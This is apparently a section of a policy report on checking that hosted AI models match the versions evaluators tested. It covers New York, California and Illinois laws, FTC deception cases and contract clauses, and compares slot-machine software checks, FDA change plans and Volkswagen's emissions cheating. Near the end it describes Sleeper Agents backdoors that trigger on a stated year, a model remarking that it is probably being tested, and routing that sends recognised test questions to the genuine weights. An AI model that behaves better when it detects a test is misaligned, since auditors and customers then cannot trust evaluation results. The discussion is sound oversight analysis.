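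New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office can adopt rules to implement the law. It might use such rules to define a substantial modification, or to ask for hashes in the disclosure statements that large developers must file. The law currently requires those statements to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models.

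| Law | What a developer must do after changing a model | What an outside auditor may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a new report if the change is substantial | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a new report if the change is substantial | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a new report if the change is substantial | "Materials reasonably necessary" for the audit |
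| California SB 813 | No specific duty | Whatever the developer allows |
| California AB 1405 | No specific duty | Whatever the developer or another law allows |

The first three laws apply to companies that train frontier models. They place no duties on a host that only runs a model someone else trained, so they would not help a customer whose host quantized a downloadable model without saying so.

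The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would come to at least $15 million for any company above the $500 million threshold. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, but California does not.

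Employees may be the first to learn of a substitution. New laws in California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, but only those responsible for handling critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the inference software might have to rely on older whistleblower laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

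### What an Illinois auditor may inspect

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor's duties include checking whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the reporting rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the law's most significant departure from the California and New York laws.

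The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The Illinois General Assembly didn't specify whether "materials" includes weights, source code or access to production servers. An auditor could argue that it needs evidence from production, because it has to know which versions the developer deployed to tell whether the developer skipped a report. The developer could answer that its release records are enough, but those records show only the changes it chose to record.

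The developer can also restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor could still hash files on site, but might not be able to take away a sample of replies to rerun elsewhere.

Even a cooperative developer may have too few records for the auditor to reconstruct a year of service. The law doesn't require a log of which weights produced each reply. The auditor could ask the developer to keep such a log from the start of each audit year, and could buy ordinary access to the model to check whether the logged replies match the ones customers receive.

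The audit report must describe the method and the information the auditor reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Readers should be able to tell from it whether the auditor examined the running service, unless the developer redacts that part.

A federal law could eventually replace these audits. Illinois lets developers follow a designated federal rule instead if, among other conditions, that rule requires equivalent audits. Under a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", the federal government would license organisations to audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

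### Voluntary audits in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes the laws as a framework for independent evaluations and audits, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

Under SB 813, a state agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider an applicant's ability to assess systems "in operation" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), which suggests that the legislature had running services in mind. However, the law gives these organizations no right of access. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

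SB 813 may still give developers a reason to show that the tested and served models match. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that could show the harmful reply came from the audited weights would presumably have a stronger defence than one with only an audit of an earlier version.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls and systems that companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors' reports must disclose any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they were given. If production was within the audit's scope and a developer provided documents but refused access to production, the auditor would normally have to report that. Auditors must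 also keep supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help with disputes over old versions.

Auditors may not evaluate systems they designed or operated for the developer, so a company that built a developer's logging or attestation system couldn't certify that system in one of these audits. Licensed accountants can instead meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards.

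Staying independent of a developer can be expensive for an auditor. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reproduces a news report that METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR's analysis used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but it's unclear whether free credits would count. An auditor that uses the developer's model for its analysis also has to know which version it is getting.

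### Testing agreements and pledges

Federal testing before release depends mostly on agreements with developers. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. Access after release would let CAISI repeat some of its tests on the public service. But if the developer supplied a separate test server, CAISI would still have to confirm that customers were getting the same model.

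In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, as ANI reported. Such evaluators would be well placed to hash the weights on production servers or watch an update, but they would need access to those servers, which a general promise to host evaluators doesn't guarantee.

Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls and an external auditor but is legally unenforceable. A company that publicly promised outside audits and then misled customers about them might still face a claim under consumer-protection law.

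### When a model's name is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Take a host that sells access to the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion-weight version:

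1. The model's name on the price list is the representation.
2. A reasonable customer would expect the name to identify the model that answers, so the substitution is likely to mislead.
3. The name is material because customers choose and pay for models by size and ability.

The FTC would have a harder case against a host that serves an eight-bit copy. Quantization often reduces accuracy only slightly, so many customers may accept it as a normal part of serving a model. The case would be stronger if the host advertised sixteen-bit weights, or knew that the copy did worse on the tasks it was sold for. A company that changes the model behind an undated name could argue that customers expect updates, but that argument is much weaker if the name includes a date.

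Disclosure also matters, but a note that customers are unlikely to read may not correct a prominent claim. A complaint about Maverick would have depended largely on whether Meta's phrase "experimental chat version" made clear enough that the advertised rating belonged to a different model.

The FTC doesn't appear to have issued an order against a company for swapping a language model under an unchanged name. The closest precedent may be *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. A television advertisement claimed to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper so that it could be shaved immediately, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court held that the undisclosed substitute was deceptive because viewers thought they were seeing a real test. By the same reasoning, a developer could deceive customers by presenting one model's test results as evidence about another.

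In a more recent case, in 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, while independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. It also alleged that the company had misrepresented the range of writing used to train the model. The order barred unsupported claims of effectiveness, but the case didn't involve replacing a model after it was tested.

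In a substitution case, the FTC would have to prove which model the company served. It can demand written answers and documents, including any deployment logs the company has kept. A statistical test like that of Gao and colleagues could justify such a demand, but probably wouldn't be enough to prove substitution by itself, because it doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch.

An FTC case may not get customers their money back. Under Section 5, the FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice and fine it for disobeying, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, it also can't use its quickest route through the courts to recover customers' money. Many state consumer-protection laws let customers sue for themselves, though some exclude business purchases. A competing host that lost sales could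 also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising.

### Version names and liability caps

Providers' service terms can strengthen a claim by making the promise more precise. In 2025 the developer documentation of three large providers offered different guarantees:

| Provider | Fixed version | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated snapshots that "do not change" | At least 60 days before retiring a public model |
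| OpenAI | Dated snapshots for consistent behaviour | Published retirement dates |
| Google's Gemini API | "Stable" versions that "usually don't change" | Two weeks before a "latest" name moves to another version |

Anthropic made the strongest promise, because it also said that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. But it didn't specify whether "identical" covered the serving software as well as the weights. This matters because Anthropic said its faults of August 2025 didn't change the weights.

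OpenAI's API could also return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to show when the serving setup changes. This may help a customer investigate an unexpected result, but like the hash in Sharif's signed replies, it comes from the provider's own software and doesn't prove which weights produced the reply.

A fixed model name may not rule out fallback routing, and it lasts only until the provider retires that version. The providers also reserved a general right to change their services. A customer that needs an unchanged model for several years would have to negotiate for that separately or run an open model itself.

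The standard business terms of all three companies also limited liability, generally to the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a customer paying $10,000 a month could recover at most $120,000, even if an unannounced change caused larger losses. Clauses against reverse engineering add some uncertainty for auditors, since a provider might object to tests designed to identify its model.

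Governments have more bargaining power. The White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs federal agencies to seek advance notice when a vendor adds new AI features or components to a service. This would probably cover a switch to another company's model. It's less clear that it would cover a switch to an eight-bit copy or a slightly retrained checkpoint of the same model, so an agency's contract should list these changes.

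### Writing an enforceable clause

A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause with five parts:

1. The contract identifies the model by the root hash of a signed manifest, which covers the weights, tokenizer, system prompt and filters. It also names the number format and serving software. If the customer relies on an evaluation, the evaluator's report should contain the same hash.
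2. It lists the changes the provider may make without permission. These might include moving to another chip of an approved type, or using an eight-bit copy that the evaluator has already tested. Every other change to the model needs the customer's consent, including fallback to another model.
3. The provider gives notice before any change, perhaps 30 days for a new checkpoint. It can fix an urgent security problem at once, but must report the change within a day and supply the new hashes.
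4. The customer or its auditor may send test requests from ordinary accounts without warning. The provider keeps a log that links each reply to a model hash, and lets an agreed third party check random entries by attestation or recomputation. The contract sets the tolerance in advance and names a referee for disputes.
5. If the provider serves an unapproved model, the customer gets a refund for the affected period and can leave without a fee. The contract can also set a fixed sum for losses that would be hard to prove, provided it is a reasonable estimate, because American courts may refuse to enforce a punitive amount. The liability cap should not apply to deliberate substitution.

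The customer's right to verify the model has to allow for false alarms. With 300 random checks a month and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per check, an honest provider would have about a 3% chance of being flagged at least once each month. A flag should therefore lead to a second check before the customer can claim a refund. If the provider has deleted the log or refuses the second check, the contract can treat either as a breach, so the customer doesn't have to prove which model was running.

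## Slot machines, medical software and cars: older rules on matching approved software

Casino regulators have long demanded evidence that the software in use matches the version they approved, which AI laws don't require. A player can't easily tell whether a slot machine pays back 95% of the money bet on it or 75%, the lowest share Nevada allows. Since 1989, the state has had rules for approving the software and keeping casinos from changing it. Regulators of medical devices and cars also tie their approvals to particular software versions, though they handle changes differently.

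### From the laboratory to the casino floor

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) covers every "control program", meaning software that affects the result of a bet, such as the random number generator or the code that pays out wins. It exempts artwork and sound unless players need them to understand the game. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer sends the software to an independent laboratory registered with the state's Gaming Control Board. The laboratory reviews the source code and tests the finished program, using methods the Board has approved.
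2. The laboratory signs a report under penalty of perjury. The report lists the SHA-1 hash of each relevant file as it will appear after installation, and describes the configuration tested. It also states that the reviewed source code produced software "materially identical" to the tested version.
3. The Board's chair approves the machine or passes the decision to the full Board and the Commission. The chair can first have the Board take apart two working machines, or order a trial of up to 180 days in a casino.
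4. In the casino, the machine checks its own programs against the approved copies whenever it starts or resets, or someone opens its door. If a program fails, the machine must refuse to run it.
5. An inspector can ask the machine for its hashes at any time and compare them with the approved ones.

The last two steps come from the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026). The inspector uses a standard connection called GAT ("game authentication terminal"). The Missouri Gaming Commission's *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* explains that GAT lets an agent verify the program without removing the circuit board from its locked compartment.

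The machine's own software computes the hash, so an altered machine could report the expected hash instead of its real one. Nevada therefore also requires a method called HMAC, which mixes a key into the hash. If the inspector picks a new key each time, a stored answer won't work, much as a nonce prevents reuse of an old attestation. An altered machine might still keep a copy of the approved software to hash while running something else. An inspector who suspects this can remove the storage and hash it on another computer.

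SHA-1 is a weak point. In 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare such a pair and submit only the harmless file for approval, though an outsider couldn't create a file to match a program that was already approved. A manifest for an AI model should use a stronger hash, such as SHA-256.

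Many regulators outside Nevada rely on GLI-11, a standard for gaming devices written by the private testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) and listed as version 3.0 in its *GLI Standards*. Like Nevada's rules, GLI-11 requires the machine to authenticate its control programs and let an outside party check them independently. It has legal force only where a regulator adopts it, as the Maine Gambling Control Unit did for bingo equipment.

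### Changes and server-run games

In Nevada, any change to a control program counts as a modification, and the manufacturer needs written approval before making it. Replacing one approved component with another doesn't count as a modification. If a change is needed urgently to stop cheating or a malfunction, the chair can approve it orally, and the manufacturer must then file a written request within 15 days.

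John Acres, a gaming inventor, told regulators that ordinary approval takes four to 12 weeks for each modification, according to The Nevada Independent's *Regulators told Nevada ‘is no longer the gold standard’*. Vixio's *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals* reports that since July 2024 the Nevada Gaming Control Board has aimed to evaluate new slot games within 45 days if they need no trial or physical inspection.

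Some games run on a central server, with the machine on the casino floor acting as a terminal. This arrangement is the closest to a hosted AI model. In Nevada the server must check its control programs at least once every 24 hours and on request, and keep the results of the automatic checks for 90 days. It must also log who changed a program, when and why. The system must require at least two people for administrator access.

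In Ontario, AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* also requires a check immediately before the system starts. The Indiana Gaming Commission extends checks to any file that may affect the game's play, results, accounting or security. By that standard, a manifest for an AI service would have to include the system prompt, the sampling code and the routing rules.

### The Ronald Harris case

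Ronald Harris worked for years as a technician in the Board's electronic division, and in the 1990s he used his inspector's knowledge of slot-machine software to rig machines. A grand jury indicted him for this and for cheating at three northern Nevada casinos while he still worked for the Board. Las Vegas Sun's *Defendant in slot-cheating ring gets probation* describes one illegal jackpot of $9,000 in Reno in September 1994. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating. He also became the first former Nevada regulator in the "black book" of people banned from the state's casinos, according to Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. A judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison, as Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports.

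Checking a machine's software against the approved version offers little protection if the person doing the check is dishonest. A dishonest AI auditor with access to a developer's servers would pose the same problem. A second person should repeat the hash using a separately obtained copy of the checking software, and neither person should be able to change files in production.

Private laboratories need supervision too. In 2018 GLI became the first independent laboratory that Nevada had disciplined, according to KNPR (2018). GLI admitted approving a cashless betting system without the required tests. KNPR puts the fine at $125,000, but the Nevada Appeal's article is titled *Nevada imposes $150,000 fine on New Jersey company*.

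Nevada forbids laboratories from having a financial interest in a manufacturer or helping to design its products. The Board can enter a laboratory at any time, and the laboratory's staff must review one another's work. But the manufacturer pays the laboratory, and the two negotiate the fee themselves. A laboratory that depends on repeat business may be reluctant to fail a large customer's product.

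### Planned changes to medical software

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must generally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily be such a change. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The EU AI Act similarly lets vendors include planned changes in their first assessment.

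The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make, how often, and whether every device will get the same update.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. This part sets the pass marks before the maker sees the new results.
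- **Impact assessment:** the risks and benefits of each change and of all the changes together, compared with leaving the device as it is.

The changed device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends limiting a plan to changes the maker can test. For example, a plan might allow a maker to retrain a model on images from a new scanner if the retrained model still detects at least 90% of cases in a fixed test set. If it detected only 89%, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. Lowering the pass mark would normally require another submission.

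One early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides a nurse or doctor in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, relying partly on a study in which eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used the software and five cardiologists judged their images. The authorisation included a plan for future changes to the software. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that identifies how large a change in technical specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also give the measurements, pass marks and methods for testing any change within its scope.

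A plan like this could cover some changes to a language model, such as a switch to eight-bit weights. Choosing the tests would be harder than for Caption Guidance, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The plan also wouldn't show which version was running. The FDA relies largely on the maker's own records and on inspections for that.

### Volkswagen's test mode

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests with software in about 482,000 diesel cars. In the standard test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the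 cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the difference by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen that had passed in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road.

Comparing hashes would not have exposed Volkswagen's fraud, because the tested cars and the sold ones could run identical software, including the code that recognised the test. Volkswagen had failed to disclose that code when it applied for approval, so regulators approved the cars without knowing what the program did.

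### The same model and a valid test

An auditor therefore has to establish both that the served model is the one the evaluator tested (identity) and that the test results are a good guide to how the model behaves in use (validity). The Maverick submission to LMArena failed on identity because Meta released a different model. Volkswagen's cars could pass on identity, but their test results were no guide to their emissions on the road.

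The four questions in the first section concern the model's identity, so a cryptographic proof could answer them perfectly even for a model that behaved well only during tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The weights were the same in both cases, so every reply would match the committed model.

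A model can behave differently under test even if nobody deliberately built in a trigger. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too favourable even if the developer is honest. This behaviour is also harder to find than Volkswagen's test-detection code. Researchers later located that code by taking the engine software apart, but a model's weights contain no readable instruction of that kind.

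A provider can also put the trigger outside the model, by sending only the test questions it recognises to the genuine weights. If the auditor is checking the weights, this counts as a mismatch, because other questions go to different weights. But if the approved system includes the routing rule, its files can match exactly and the test results will still be misleading.

After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably encounter. The European Union began requiring emissions tests on public roads in 2017. AI evaluators can similarly check their conclusions against samples of real use, where privacy allows.

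Gambling rules offer other ways to make a test more representative. Gaming Laboratories International's *Composite Submission Requirements Version 1.2* (2016), since replaced by a newer version, describes testing a random number generator with 51 million draws, produced exactly as in live play. Nevada requires a machine in a diagnostic or demonstration mode to show a prominent notice. For games involving skill, the machine must compare its actual payout with the theoretical one every 10,000 games. It stops if the two differ by more than four percentage points in three consecutive comparisons. These comparisons can reveal a problem even when every file matches the approved version.

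### What carries over to hosted AI models

Nevada's inspectors have physical access to slot machines and can remove their storage. Customers of a hosted AI model don't have physical access to its servers, but a regulator could require it for inspectors. Nevada already requires the main servers for online gambling to be in the state unless the Board's chair allows otherwise. A similar rule for AI would be expensive for companies that serve customers worldwide from a few data centres, though a regulator might accept inspections by a trusted counterpart abroad.

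Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. If Anthropic had needed to wait four weeks for approval of each repair in 2025, the faults would have affected its customers for longer. An emergency procedure like Nevada's would avoid this delay, and pre-approved components and change plans could cover many routine updates. A regulator could then reserve full review for changes that these measures don't cover.

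A laboratory can hash a large model's weights in minutes, but it can't read them as it reads a slot machine's source code. Nevada can exempt a game's artwork because designers can usually separate it from the code that determines the odds. A language model's weights aren't divided this way, so changing a small share of them to make the model's tone friendlier could also change which dangerous requests it answers.

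Exact comparisons are also easier for slot machines, because the same program, given the same random numbers and player choices, should always produce the same result. For a language model, a regulator could demand an exact match for the stored weights but would usually have to allow for differences in the replies caused by rounding.

Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required* (2020), anyone who operates an unapproved model of slot machine, or one with an unapproved significant modification, faces disciplinary action. The regulator doesn't have to show that the change cheated a player. An AI law could likewise penalise a provider for serving an unapproved version, even if no one proves harm, but it would first have to require approval and define which changes need it.
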